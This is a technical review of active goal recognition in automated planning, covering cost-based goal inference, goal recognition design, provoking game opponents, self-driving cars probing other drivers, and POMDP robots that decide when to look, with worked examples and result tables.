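# Active goal recognition: observers that act to find out what another agent is trying to do

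## Goal recognition, and what changes when the observer can act

Goal recognition is the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Researchers in automated planning have studied it for uses such as intrusion detection, computer games, robots that work alongside people, and homes that monitor residents with disabilities. The agent whose goal is unknown is called the actor, and the person or program trying to infer that goal is the observer. The observer usually starts with a finite list of candidate goals and has to find the right one. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, describes goal recognition as one part of plan recognition, which also involves inferring the sequence of actions the actor intends to use to reach the goal.

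*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) uses the example of an airport hall with two exits, one for domestic flights and one for international flights. A grid divides the floor into squares. A traveller enters in the middle of the near wall. Each exit is four squares ahead of her and two squares to the side, one on the left and one on the right. She can step forwards, backwards or sideways but not diagonally, so the shortest walk to either exit takes six steps.

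If a person heading for an exit first steps to the right, she is probably going to the exit on the right. If she walks straight ahead, an observer can't yet tell which exit she wants. A passive observer, such as a fixed camera, can only watch what she does. An active observer can also move to get a better angle, or wheel a barrier into her way and see which side she takes.

### Recognition by planning

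Early goal recognisers mostly relied on a plan library, a hand-made catalogue of the ways to reach each goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the catalogue with a planner, a program that takes a description of the available actions and their costs and searches for a low-cost sequence that reaches a goal. They assume that the actor is rational and follows a plan with the lowest possible cost. For each candidate goal, the observer compares the lowest cost of any plan with the lowest cost of a plan that contains the observed actions in order, and keeps the goal only if the two are equal. For example, a traveller whose first step is to the right can still reach the right exit in six steps, the fewest possible. Reaching the left exit now takes her eight steps in total, more than the shortest route from her starting point, so the observer rules it out.

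Ordinary planners don't take observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner encode the observations in the planning problem itself. For each observed action, they add a fact that becomes true only when the plan performs that action after all the earlier observed ones. They also add these facts to the goal, so any plan that solves the new problem includes the observed actions in the order they were seen.

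This test filters goals without weighing them, and it has no tolerance for a wasted step. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gave the example of a walker on an 11-by-11 grid who arrives at one of six possible goals by a roundabout route. No shortest path to any of the six fits what the walker did, so the earlier test would rule out all of them, including the right one. Their remedy was to keep the extra cost as a number and turn it into a probability. In its simplest form the calculation starts from a cost difference:

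Δ(G) = c(G, O) − c(G)

Here c(G, O) is the cost of the cheapest plan for goal G that fits the observations O, and c(G) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G overall. The cost difference gives the likelihood of the observations under each goal, and Bayes' rule combines that with the prior probability P(G), which is how likely the goal was before anyone saw anything:

P(O | G) = e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

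P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

The constant α makes the probabilities add up to one. The positive constant β sets how strongly the observer expects the actor to be efficient.

Suppose that β is 1 and that both exits are equally likely at the start. The traveller steps right. The right exit has a cost difference of 0 and a likelihood of 1/2. The left exit has a cost difference of 8 − 6 = 2 and a likelihood of 0.135/1.135, or about 0.119. The probability of the right exit is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.119), which is about 0.81. The same arithmetic covers other walks:

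| Seen so far | Extra cost, left exit | Extra cost, right exit | P(left) | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One step right | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Two steps right | 4 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Four steps ahead | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Four steps ahead, then one right | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

These figures depend heavily on β and the prior, both of which the observer has to supply. With β at 0.5, which suits an actor who dawdles, the first step to the right gives the right exit a probability of only 0.65. With β back at 1 but nine in ten travellers bound for the left exit, the same step gives the right exit about 0.32, so the left exit remains the better guess.

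Ramírez and Geffner's original formula subtracts a slightly different quantity, the cost of the cheapest plan that does *not* fit the observations. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, proved that in navigation the two versions of Δ are equal unless every cheapest path to the goal runs through the observations. In that case the original favours the goal somewhat, because any cheapest path to it would produce those observations. With three exits ahead, the middle one directly in line with the entrance, and an actor who walks straight towards it, the original gave the middle exit a probability of 0.342 and the others 0.329 each, while the simpler version gave all three 0.333. The difference is small, and the case never came up in their randomly generated problems. The original also took between four and twelve times as long to compute on maps of connected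 rooms, and it fails in a maze with a single route, because the cost of the missing alternative is infinite.

Both versions compare only the best plans and ignore how many there are. Masters and Sardina construct a map with two shortest paths to one goal and 3,003 to another. A step that lies on a shortest path to both goals favours neither, even though someone choosing among shortest paths at random would be far more likely to take that step on the way to the first goal.

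The method works well on standard tests, though how far it narrows down the goal depends on how much the observer sees. In one test, the actor stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With a tenth of the actions visible, Ramírez and Geffner found the true word among the top-ranked candidates every time, but on average six words tied for the top rank. With half of the actions visible, the average fell to just over two. Each figure comes from only 15 problems, though a drop in ties is to be expected when the observer sees more.

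### Two ways to get stuck

The fourth row of the table shows that a passive observer can see every step and still be unable to tell which goal the traveller has. The traveller has walked the length of the hall, but the odds are still even because the shortest paths to both exits begin that way, so a better camera would not help.

Goal recognition can also fail because the observer has a poor view. The traveller may turn right at once, which would reveal the goal, but do so behind a pillar. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) show that an observer who sees everything fails only when the behaviour fits several goals, whereas one with gaps in its view can fail even when the behaviour fits a single goal.

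A sensing action, such as turning a camera, walking round the pillar or checking whether a door is open, gives the observer information without changing the actor's options. It helps when the evidence exists but the observer is missing it. An intervention changes the actor's options or surroundings, and it can create evidence that would not otherwise have existed. For example, a barrier directly in front of the entrance forces the traveller to step left or right straight away, so her first step reveals which exit she is heading for. Either exit is still six steps away, so the barrier doesn't lengthen her route.

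Sometimes the observer needs both a barrier and an extra sensor. Keren and colleagues put the same barrier into a hall where sensors covered only some of the squares, and the traveller could again take a step before revealing her goal. Adding one sensor, on the square to the right of the entrance, prevented this.

To choose among such actions, the observer needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over everything it cannot see. In the table, only the goal is hidden, but if the traveller can walk behind a pillar, the belief must also cover her position.

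Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possibilities and measured in bits. Even odds on two exits give 1 bit, the probability of 0.81 after one step to the right gives about 0.71, and certainty gives zero. An observer doesn't know in advance what it will see, but it can compare two actions by how much each would lower the entropy on average.

Reducing entropy is not always worthwhile, particularly for a robot with other work to do. This tradeoff is usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes how to choose actions when the true state is only partly visible. A POMDP specifies the possible states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the observations that may follow, and the rewards. For an active observer, the hidden part of the state includes the actor's goal.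 The solution is a policy that assigns an action to every belief. Unless the designer adds a reward for information, looking helps only when it leads to better actions later. Only small problems can be solved exactly, so most systems approximate.

An evaluation should also measure how early a system succeeds. One such measure is convergence, the share of the actor's plan that remains when the observer settles on the right goal. If the traveller walks four steps ahead and then turns, the observer settles at the fifth step of six and convergence is 1/6, or 0.17. With the barrier at the entrance, the observer settles at the first step and convergence is 5/6, or 0.83. An observer that never settles on the right goal scores zero.

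### Unaware, cooperative and resisting actors

So far we have assumed a traveller who only wants to reach her exit. Keren and colleagues distinguish three relations between actor and observer. In keyhole recognition, the actor is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it, so she behaves as she would if unobserved. In intended recognition, she helps the observer identify her goal. In adversarial recognition, which Pereira calls obstructed, she tries to conceal it.

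Most methods, including the cost-difference formula, suit the keyhole case. That case no longer strictly applies once the observer intervenes, because the actor has to respond to the barrier even if she thinks it is ordinary airport furniture. If she guesses why it is there, she may start to resist. Sensing is less likely to provoke resistance, as long as she doesn't notice the camera turning.

If the actor is helpful, the observer can ask about its goal. The 2020 survey *Goal Recognition Design*, by Keren, Gal and Karpas, describes a system that chooses each question by how much the answer should narrow the list of possible goals.

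A resisting actor undermines the formula's assumption that people avoid unnecessary effort. The survey gives an example in the same hall. A traveller bound for the left exit, who can take four more steps than she needs, goes two squares right and four ahead to the right exit, then crosses to the left. With β at 1, the formula gives the wrong exit a probability of 0.97 from her second step to her sixth. The left exit becomes the more likely one only at her ninth step out of ten. Raising β makes the observer even surer of the wrong exit during the first six steps, because it strengthens the assumption that she avoids unnecessary effort.

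### Changing the hall beforehand

The barrier at the entrance comes from goal recognition design, which Keren and colleagues began in 2014. The designer alters the environment before an actor enters it, so that she will reveal her goal early. To score a layout, they introduced worst-case distinctiveness, the length of the longest path prefix that begins an optimal plan for at least two candidate goals and so leaves the goal open. It is 4 in the open hall and 0 with the single barrier. They compute it with an ordinary planner by sending two imaginary travellers through the hall, one to each exit, and counting each step they take together as slightly shorter. The reduction is too small to make either traveller leave a shortest path, so they stay together as long as they can, and the number of steps they share is the worst-case distinctiveness. The designer may remove actions, as a barrier does,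 but may not lengthen the optimal plan for any goal. Under that rule, the better of their two search methods improved between 9 and 47 per cent of the test problems, depending on the domain. In the rest, either no permitted change helped or the search reached its half-hour limit.

This worst-case guarantee holds only for actors who take optimal paths in full view. Keren and colleagues calculate that if travellers may waste up to two steps, worst-case distinctiveness in the hall is 6, the single barrier does not change it, and the designer needs three barriers to bring it back to 0. Offline design also commits the observer in advance, so the barriers are in place for every traveller, including those whose goal would have been obvious within a step or two.

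An observer that waits can limit its barriers to places where the path so far leaves the actor's goal unclear. *Active Goal Recognition Design* (Gall, Ruml and Keren, 2021) extends the design problem to this online setting, in which the observer and actor alternate moves and time passes while the observer decides. The 2020 survey by Keren and colleagues lists eleven offline models and only three online ones. The oldest of those three, from 2011, predates the term "goal recognition design". Its observer provokes an opponent to make it reveal its intentions.

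## Provoking an opponent and reading the reaction

In a real-time strategy game, players gather resources, build bases and raise armies simultaneously rather than in turns. Suppose enemy units stop just outside the only exit from a player's base. They may be waiting for reinforcements before they attack, or they may be blockading the base while the enemy takes the rest of the map. The player should build defences if an attack is coming, but should break a blockade as soon as possible, because defences are useless against it. A passive observer can't tell which it is while the enemy units stand still.

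Bisson (2012), in *La reconnaissance de plan des adversaires*, suggests that the player send a few units to attack and then pull them back. An enemy preparing an assault may take the retreat as weakness and give chase, while one running a blockade will stay put because chasing would open a gap in the line. Here the player is the observer, the opponent is the actor, and the feint is an intervention.

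Bisson's master's thesis expands a two-page paper, *Provoking Opponents to Facilitate the Recognition of their Intentions*, by Bisson, Kabanza and colleagues (2011). Keren and colleagues list the paper's model in their survey. A year earlier, Kabanza and colleagues described a recogniser for real-time strategy games in *Opponent Behaviour Recognition for Real-Time Strategy Games*, a paper for AAAI's *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* workshop.

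Bisson credits the idea of provoking an opponent to Tambe and Rosenbloom, who worked on air combat. Their observer kept only its most likely hypothesis and chose manoeuvres from a list an expert had written in advance. Bisson and colleagues' observer works out its own provocations from a library of plans.

### Plans that include reactions

Each plan in the library is a finite state machine. In each state, the actor performs one action, and it moves to another state when a particular event occurs, such as reaching a destination or sighting an enemy. Bisson and colleagues chose this format because game developers often use it to program computer-controlled players.

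In the blockade plan, for example, the actor first moves to the exit of the enemy base, then waits there and attacks any enemy units it sees. The observer can't make the actor arrive, but it can cause the sighting by sending some units out. Bisson and colleagues call this kind of event provokable. Because the library specifies what follows each event, the observer can predict how an actor would react under each plan.

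The observer tracks the possibilities with a method based on PHATT (Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker), a passive recogniser by Geib and Goldman. A hypothesis in PHATT is a set of plans the actor may be carrying out at once, together with how far it has got in each. After each action, the program considers it both as the next step of a plan already under way and as the first step of a new one. It then weights each hypothesis by how likely the actor was to adopt those plans and to choose the observed actions from those open to it. Real values for these probabilities are hard to obtain, so researchers often treat the options as equally likely, which gives an action chosen from three options a probability of one third.

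### Choosing a provocation

For each provokable event, the program simulates every reaction the actor might have, works out which hypotheses would remain after each one, and averages the resulting entropy.

Suppose four plans are equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits. Two are assaults, one on the main base and one on a secondary base. The other two are blockades with different purposes. If the observer feints, the enemy will either give chase, which leaves only the two assaults, or stay put, which leaves only the two blockades. Either reaction leaves two equally likely plans, or 1 bit of entropy, so the feint's expected reduction in entropy is 1 bit.

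The score that Bisson actually computes is slightly different:

D(φ) = H(ℋ) / log₂|ℋ| − Σₐ P(a) · H(ℋₐ) / log₂|ℋₐ|

φ is the event, ℋ is the current set of hypotheses and ℋₐ is the set that would remain after reaction a. H is entropy, and the vertical bars give the number of hypotheses in a set. A reaction can eliminate some hypotheses and generate others, so Bisson divides each entropy by the largest value possible for a set of that size. This keeps D between −1 and 1. If D is negative, the observer expects to end up more confused and should wait.

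The program considers a provocation only when the current entropy reaches a threshold. It chooses the event with the highest D and provokes it only if D reaches a second threshold. A planner then finds a sequence of actions that will bring the event about.

In the four-plan example, dividing by the size of the set can make D zero even though the feint rules out two of the plans. The entropy is 2 bits out of a possible 2 before the feint, and 1 bit out of a possible 1 afterwards if the program drops the plans it has ruled out. The table compares the feint with two other provocations, counting a single remaining plan as zero uncertainty.

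| How the reactions divide the four plans | Average entropy left | Reduction in bits | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One and three | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Each plan separately | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Measured in bits, a provocation that divides the plans evenly is better than one that singles out a plan, but D ranks the second higher. With a threshold of 0.5 on D, the value Bisson used in his main tests, the program would not make the feint, even though the player could learn from it whether to build defences. Keeping the eliminated plans in the count would fix this. The feint would then score 0.5, and the provocation that singles out one plan would score 0.41. Real sets of hypotheses are larger and less even than this one, so it is hard to say how much the problem affected the results.

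### How much provocation helped

Bisson and colleagues tested the method on five artificial behaviours with very similar openings. In each of 500 scenarios, a scripted opponent pursued two of the five and chose at random among the actions those behaviours allowed. The provoking observer gave the correct pair a mean probability of 0.946, while PHATT gave it 0.762. The provoking observer also detected the goal earlier, by about 20 per cent of the plan's length.

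For his thesis, Bisson ran a similar experiment with opponents pursuing between one and four plans at once, again averaging over 500 scenarios. He reported convergence as the share of the scenario that had passed. The table shows the share remaining instead, so higher values mean earlier convergence.

| Plans at once | Correct goal ranked top, provoking | Correct goal ranked top, passive | Convergence, provoking | Convergence, passive |
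|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Provocation helped most when the opponent had only one or two plans. With four, the provoking observer ranked the correct goal first no more often than the passive one. Convergence also came late with several plans, partly because Bisson counted the whole combination of plans as the goal from the start, and its probability stays at zero until the opponent has begun every plan in it.

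The passive figures for a single plan seem inconsistent. If the observer failed in 38 per cent of scenarios and each failure counted as zero, average convergence could not exceed 0.62, but the reported average is higher. The two columns probably treat failures differently.

For two plans, the mean final probability of the correct goal was 0.682 with provocation and 0.397 without. These figures are far below those from 2011, although both experiments drew on five behaviours. Provoking helped in both experiments, but how much it helped seems to depend a lot on the details of the plans and the program.

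The design of the thesis experiment also favored provocation. Unless the observer provoked them, the scripted opponents took only actions that followed events outside the observer's control, so the passive observer never saw the reactions that were supposed to reveal their plans. In a real game, its ordinary moves would sometimes trigger those reactions. The scripted opponents also reacted to every provocation, which a human player might not.

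Bisson also tried an observer that provoked at random. It generally did better than one that never provoked, but not as well as one that used the entropy rule. So some of the benefit comes from seeing any reaction, and choosing provocations carefully adds more. When Bisson set both thresholds very low, the observer provoked too readily and did worse early in the scenarios than under any other setting, though it recovered later.

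### When provocation backfires

With two plans, the provoking observer did slightly worse on average than the passive one during roughly the first third of the scenario. Bisson attributes this to provocations that raised the probability of wrong hypotheses. A provocation can reduce entropy by making the observer more certain of a wrong hypothesis.

Suppose that two plans remain, the true one and a rival, each with probability 0.5. The opponent responds to a provocation with the only move possible under the rival plan, which is also one of three possible under the true plan. If the observer treats those three as equally likely, the probability of the true plan falls to 0.25. Entropy also falls, from 1 bit to 0.81, so by the program's measure the provocation has succeeded.

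This is harmless in the long run if the opponent chooses at random, because two times in three its response will rule out the rival. But if the opponent strongly prefers the ambiguous response, the observer will be wrong almost every time.

The recogniser's probabilities are a more likely cause of the dip than bad luck alone. The dip appears in an average over 500 scenarios, and an observer with accurate probabilities should, on average, put more weight on the truth as it sees more. Bisson also found a bias in the probabilities when he tested the program separately, without provocation. He took 155 openings from professional games of *StarCraft: Brood War* and had the program identify the strategy in each. Three of the five strategies, known as 9 Pool, 12 Pool and 12 Hatch, start in nearly the same way. The program favoured 9 Pool, the shortest of the three, until the player did something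 that ruled it out. Convergence was 0.82 for 9 Pool but only 0.31 for 12 Pool.

Bisson and colleagues conclude that choosing a good provocation depends heavily on the accuracy of the underlying recogniser. In their 2011 test, wrong hypotheses tended to disappear as the opponent took more actions, but this helps less in a game where the player has to act on an early guess.

The program's other main weakness is that it considers only the opponent's next reaction. It therefore assigns no value to a manoeuvre that reveals nothing immediately but makes a decisive provocation possible later.

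Considering only the reaction also ignores how the provocation affects the observer. In another of Bisson's scenarios, enemy units attack a player's secondary base and then retreat across a bridge before the player has fought back. They may be saving themselves or leading the player towards units hidden underground on the far side. The player can find out by sending one unit after them. If they turn and fight, it was a trap, and the player has lost one unit. Sending the whole army would reveal the same thing but might lose the game. If the expected reactions are the same, D is the same for both options, because the formula has no term for what the player might lose.

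Bisson proposes adding the cost of the provocation to the score, with weights that the user sets. A fuller solution would plan provocations together with the player's other moves, as in a POMDP, but he considers this impractical for all but very simple problems. In a scenario modelled on a typical game, just tracking the hypotheses used up the program's gigabyte of memory after 21 of the 25 actions. Simulating several reactions ahead would be harder still, though Bisson suggests that the program could save time by considering only the most probable hypotheses.

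He also assumes that the opponent doesn't realise the observer is provoking it, and so has no reason to fake a reaction. That is a strong assumption for a method designed for use against adversaries.

### Asking the actor

An observer on good terms with the actor can ask about its plans. In *Sequential Plan Recognition*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues start from the same problem as Bisson, that several hypotheses fit the actor's behaviour. Their observer picks a plan from one of the hypotheses and asks whether it matches the actor's intentions. It then uses the answer to update the list of hypotheses and choose the next question.

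Questions interrupt people, so the observer tries to narrow the list with as few as possible. Mirsky and colleagues propose several ways of choosing them, some based on which plan is most likely and others on how much information the answer should provide, and these can lead to different questions. If the observer is already 90 per cent sure that the actor is following a certain plan, asking about it yields only 0.47 bits on average, because the answer will probably be yes, whereas asking about a plan with a probability of 50 per cent yields one bit. A hypothesis may contain several plans, so a single question can confirm or eliminate many hypotheses.

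On two test domains from earlier research, their methods substantially reduced the number of hypotheses and needed fewer questions than a baseline. The longer version, *Sequential plan recognition* (2018), also analyses the problem's computational complexity and how features of the domain affect performance and running time.

A question of this kind is a sensing action. The observer doesn't have to risk anything or know how an actor following each plan would react to a provocation. This works only if the actor knows its own plan and will describe it honestly, which rules out the opponent outside the base.

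A helpful observer can also test a guess by acting on it. Bisson describes a robot by Schrempf and colleagues that works alongside a person. When unsure what the person wants, the robot picks one possibility and starts helping with that, then changes course if the person's behaviour shows the guess was wrong. A wrong guess may waste a little of a human partner's time, but Bisson points out that the same approach could be disastrous against an opponent.

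### Nudging another driver

Drivers on a motorway usually have no reason to hide what they are doing, but another car can't stop to ask them. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues designed a self-driving car that nudges towards a nearby driver's lane to find out whether she is paying attention. An attentive driver is likely to slow down or make room, while a distracted one is more likely to carry on as before.

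They model the driver as maximising a reward, which includes making progress and avoiding a collision. Her internal state, such as whether she is attentive, affects that reward and therefore how she responds to the other car. The self-driving car keeps a belief about this state and updates it as she reacts. When planning its movements, it adds the expected fall in the belief's entropy to its driving reward. It can therefore choose a safer nudge over one that is informative but dangerous, a comparison Bisson's program cannot make.

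Sadigh and colleagues tested the car in simulation and with people using a driving simulator. The car estimated the driver's state more accurately when it probed than when it only watched.

In this work, the car infers the other driver's style, which is not quite a goal. Knowing that a driver is attentive helps the car predict whether she will let it in, but is little help in predicting where she is going. To infer a destination by the same method, the car would need a model of how drivers with different destinations respond to a nudge, and the nudge would be informative only if those responses differed.

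## Deciding when to look while doing other work

Most robots that need to recognise a person's goal also have other work to do. A self-driving car that nudges towards another lane to test a driver, for example, still has to complete its journey. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to clean the bathroom, fetch food from the kitchen and open the right one of two doors for a person who is about to leave. The robot can't see her from the bathroom, so watching her delays the cleaning, even if running the camera uses no resources.

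### One model for two tasks

Amato and Baisero start with two ordinary planning problems, one for the observer and one for the actor. The observer knows how the actor can move and which goals it might have, but not which one it is pursuing. They then merge the two into a single problem for the observer, whose state has three parts:

s = (observer's state, actor's state, actor's goal)

The observer can work, look or decide. Working covers everything it does for its own task, including moving around. Looking shows it where the actor is. Deciding commits it to one candidate goal, for example by opening a door. Each action has a penalty or a reward, which may depend on where the two agents are.

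The actor keeps moving towards its goal while the observer works or looks, and the goal never changes. The observer always knows its own state. If it looks, it sees the actor's position without error. Some versions have no separate looking action, and the observer sees the actor whenever the two are in line of sight.

In the two original problems, the actor knows its position and goal, the observer knows the state of its own work, and every action has a predictable result. Uncertainty arises only when the observer has to plan for both at once, because it never sees the actor's goal and often can't see its position. Two situations that look identical to the observer may call for different doors. The observer therefore needs a policy that depends on its belief, which makes the combined problem a POMDP.

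This model gives no reward for information itself, so looking is worthwhile only if it leads to a better action later. Bisson's program and the self-driving car both counted a fall in entropy as valuable in itself. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) similarly balances information gained against task performance when it steers a person towards situations that reveal her goal.

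### The corridor and the map

Amato and Baisero tested the model in two small simulated domains. The first is a corridor with 21 positions, ten on either side of the middle, and a door at each. The actor walks to a randomly chosen door and waits there until the observer, who works somewhere else, opens it remotely.

The map domain is a room with walls, four task stations for the actor and work stations for the observer. One task station, chosen at random, is the actor's goal. The actor visits the other three first, always going to the nearest unvisited one, then goes to its goal and waits there for help. The observer can help only by going to the goal station, and a wall blocks the view from its work station.

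| Observer's action | Corridor | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 |
| Work | 10 | 5 at a work station, −10 elsewhere |
| Look | −2 | No separate action |
| Move one square | Not possible | −1 |
| Open a door or offer help | 100 if right, −100 if wrong | 100 if right, −100 if wrong |

In both domains, the observer must also make the right choice at the right time. It incurs a penalty of 100 if it opens the correct door before the actor reaches it, or if it offers help before the actor has finished at the other stations.

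Looking in the corridor leaves the observer 12 worse off than working, because it loses 2 by looking and gives up the 10 it could have earned. Opening a door on a guess is better than a step of work only if the guess has a probability above 0.55 of being correct, and at the start that probability is 1 in 21 for each door.

### How much the observer earned

Amato and Baisero compared their results with three altered versions of each domain. In one, the observer always sees the actor's position without having to look, so the best return in this version is an upper bound on the return in the original domain. The other two versions each put a penalty of a million on one kind of action. Penalising decisions leaves an observer that only does its own work, and penalising work leaves one that only tries to recognise the goal. An observer in the original domain could always choose to ignore one of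 its tasks, so its best return must be at least as high as the best return in either of these two versions.

They computed a policy for each version with SARSOP, a program that solves POMDPs in advance, and ran 1,000 simulated episodes with each policy. The mean returns were as follows:

| Version | Corridor | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Free observation | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Active observer | 205.3 | 102.8 |
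| Own work only | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Recognition only | 68.1 | 53.3 |

How the versions were built largely determines the order of the rows, so the gaps between them are more informative. With free observation, the corridor observer earned 66.0 more than it did by working alone. The active observer, which had to give up reward to look, gained 48.2, or 73 per cent of that. In the map domain, it achieved 94 per cent of the gain from free observation.

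Amato and Baisero suggest using these gaps to check a problem's design. If the active observer does almost as well as one with free observation, it can combine the two tasks efficiently, perhaps because a few well-timed looks are enough. If it does little better than an observer with only one task, the rewards may be so unbalanced that the active observer is neglecting the other task.

### Why it pays to look late

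In the corridor, the best policy is for the observer to work for several steps and then look once. If the actor is standing at a door, the observer opens it. Otherwise, the observer goes back to work and checks again a few steps later. Uncertainty about the goal falls more slowly than it would with free observation or no other work, but it reaches the same level by the time the observer has to act.

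The timing makes sense given what a look can reveal. The published returns are consistent with 30-step episodes in which the actor starts in the middle and each step's reward is worth 5 per cent less than the one before. After one step, a look identifies the door in one case out of 21 and otherwise shows only whether the actor went left or right. After seven steps, an actor bound for any door within six positions of the middle has already stopped, so a look identifies the door in 13 cases out of 21. After ten steps, a look always identifies the door.

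On those assumptions, different ways of looking would earn these average returns:

| When the observer looks | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Never | 157.1 |
| Every step until it knows the door | 160.6 |
| Once, at step 10 | 203.4 |
| At step 7, then at step 10 if still unsure | 204.8 |
| Every step, for free | 223.5 |

An observer that looks at every step learns which door to open as early as possible, but it scores barely higher than one that ignores the actor altogether. A single look at step 10 scores almost as well as the best policy. Opening the door one step later lowers the score by only about 4.5 points, so making the actor wait two more steps is worthwhile if it saves a look.

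Convergence would be misleading here. In this corridor, an observer that identifies the door only after the actor has reached it is close to optimal, but it scores zero because none of the actor's plan remains. Convergence suits an observer whose only job is recognition, or one that needs time to prepare before the actor arrives.

In the map domain, the observer goes straight to its work station and works until the actor should be nearing its last stop. It then goes to find the actor, helps, and returns to work. It helps between steps 13 and 16, depending on the station, compared with steps 12 to 14 when it can always see the actor. Leaving work earlier to track the actor more closely would not be worth the step or two it might save.

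### When the answer would change the next action

The same reasoning applies to an observer that can ask a question instead of looking. *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Macke, Mirsky and Stone, 2021) studies a robot that can ask a teammate about its goal but incurs a penalty for asking. For any two candidate goals, the paper identifies the period when the teammate's behaviour might still fit both, which ends at Keren and colleagues' worst-case distinctiveness. It also identifies the period when the robot's best action may depend on which goal is correct. A question about the two goals can be worth asking only while these periods overlap.

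In one of their examples, the robot has to go to whichever of two goals its teammate doesn't choose. The teammate's path may remain ambiguous until its fifth step. If the robot's own routes to the two goals separate at step 4, asking for the teammate's goal may be useful at step 4 or 5. If they don't separate until step 7, the robot never needs to ask, because the teammate will have revealed its goal by then.

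Even within the overlap, asking may not be worthwhile if the teammate is likely to reveal its goal soon anyway. Macke and colleagues therefore estimate how many steps the robot can expect to wait for a revealing action, and have it ask only if the expected saving exceeds the penalty for asking.

They tested this on a robot that had to bring the right tool to a worker at one of 50 workstations. The robot could ask whether the worker's goal was among a set of stations, and some tests added a penalty for each station it named. Without the penalty, the method did about as well as simpler rules for choosing questions. As the penalty rose, the method did much better than those rules, and at the highest penalty it asked 23 per cent fewer questions than it did with no penalty. These results assume that the worker answers truthfully and always takes an optimal route.

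### Evidence that doesn't last

Looking late works well in the corridor because the actor waits at its door, so the evidence only gets better with time. In other settings the evidence may disappear. *Towards Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants Through Online POMDP Planning* (Saborío and Hertzberg, 2024) describes a factory worker assembling one of two objects that need different tools but share almost all their parts. A robot that is busy elsewhere when the worker picks up the one distinctive part may miss the only action that shows which object is being built. The paper suggests that the robot may need to be able to inspect the object itself, which would still show the difference later.

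Their simulated maintenance robot faces a similar problem whenever it fetches something. Its reward falls by 0.5 when it looks at the worker, rises by 5 when it brings a tool the worker needs, and falls by 10 when it brings one the worker doesn't need. Each trip takes several steps, and the robot can't see what the worker does during them. The robot therefore has to consider both whether it knows enough to go and what it may miss on the way.

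### What the designer has to supply

The best time to look depends on rewards that the designer sets by hand. If the reward for work in the corridor were 50 per step instead of 10, two steps of work would earn 100, while looking and then choosing the right door would earn 98. The observer would then do best to keep working and leave the actor standing at its door. The rewards also include no direct penalty for making the actor wait. If the observer looks only once, at step 10, the actor has already waited nearly five steps on average, which may be acceptable for a delivery robot but not for a person who needs help.

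In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) criticise this reliance on manually designed rewards, which they say require a lot of knowledge about the domain. They instead reward the observer for being confident about the goal. This avoids having to set a penalty for each action, but they also remove the observer's other work, so their method can't determine how much of that work to give up for a look. If a robot has two jobs, someone still has to decide how much each one matters.

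Amato and Baisero's observer also needs an accurate model of the actor. In the corridor, it assumes that an actor who has stopped has arrived. If a real person paused halfway, the observer would rule out the door she wanted, open the nearest one and lose 100. The general POMDP framework allows for unpredictable movement and unreliable sensors, but their experiments include neither.

A more realistic observer could allow for several kinds of behaviour. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments*, infer the actor's type along with its goal, and predict its next move with a model trained on recorded behaviour. Convergence was usually worse than with a hand-written model when the observer used all of the learned model's predictions, regardless of confidence. On the smallest grid, with the actor starting nearby, it was 0.28,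 compared with 0.38 for the hand-written model. Using only the confident predictions raised it to 0.37. When the actor started slightly farther away on the same grid, this approach scored 0.31 and the hand-written model 0.29, a small advantage at best.

An early look may be more useful than it appears if the observer has to learn how the actor behaves. Sahak, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *SPARROW*, study a related problem in robot navigation. When something blocks its path, their robot can wait, take another route or spend time identifying the obstacle. Identifying it helps the robot choose between waiting and rerouting, and also learn how long that kind of obstacle usually lasts. Because this knowledge is useful on later trips, the robot will sometimes spend longer on an obstacle than the current trip justifies, but it has less reason to do so as fewer trips remain. Amato and Baisero's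 observer has no such reason to look early, because it knows from the start how the actor behaves.

Computation was a more immediate obstacle, because SARSOP could not solve versions of the domain with more than about 6,000 states, and the map domain already has 6,084. The room has only 13 open squares, judging by the reported counts. The observer and the actor can each be on any of those squares, and there are 36 combinations of the final station and the stations still to visit. By the same count, a fifth task station would raise the total to 14,365 states.

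Amato and Baisero expected that planners that choose one action at a time using tree search could handle much larger problems, and Saborío and Hertzberg later used two such planners on a problem with more than 10¹¹ states. Their simulated robot keeps a worker supplied with parts and glue for two toy trucks, with a penalty of 0.5 for each look and 2 for each delivery. With enough computation per step, both planners completed every run. Saborío and Hertzberg did not test versions with unpenalized looks or no looks, so we can't tell from their results how much the timing of the looks contributed. In one run they examined closely, the robot restocked the parts the worker needed, brought the right glue in advance, and never refilled the empty container of yellow cabins, which neither truck used.

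## Planning tests that rule goals out

Amato and Baisero's robot has to decide when to look, but it can observe only the actor's location. Other observers can choose what to check, and some checks need preparation.

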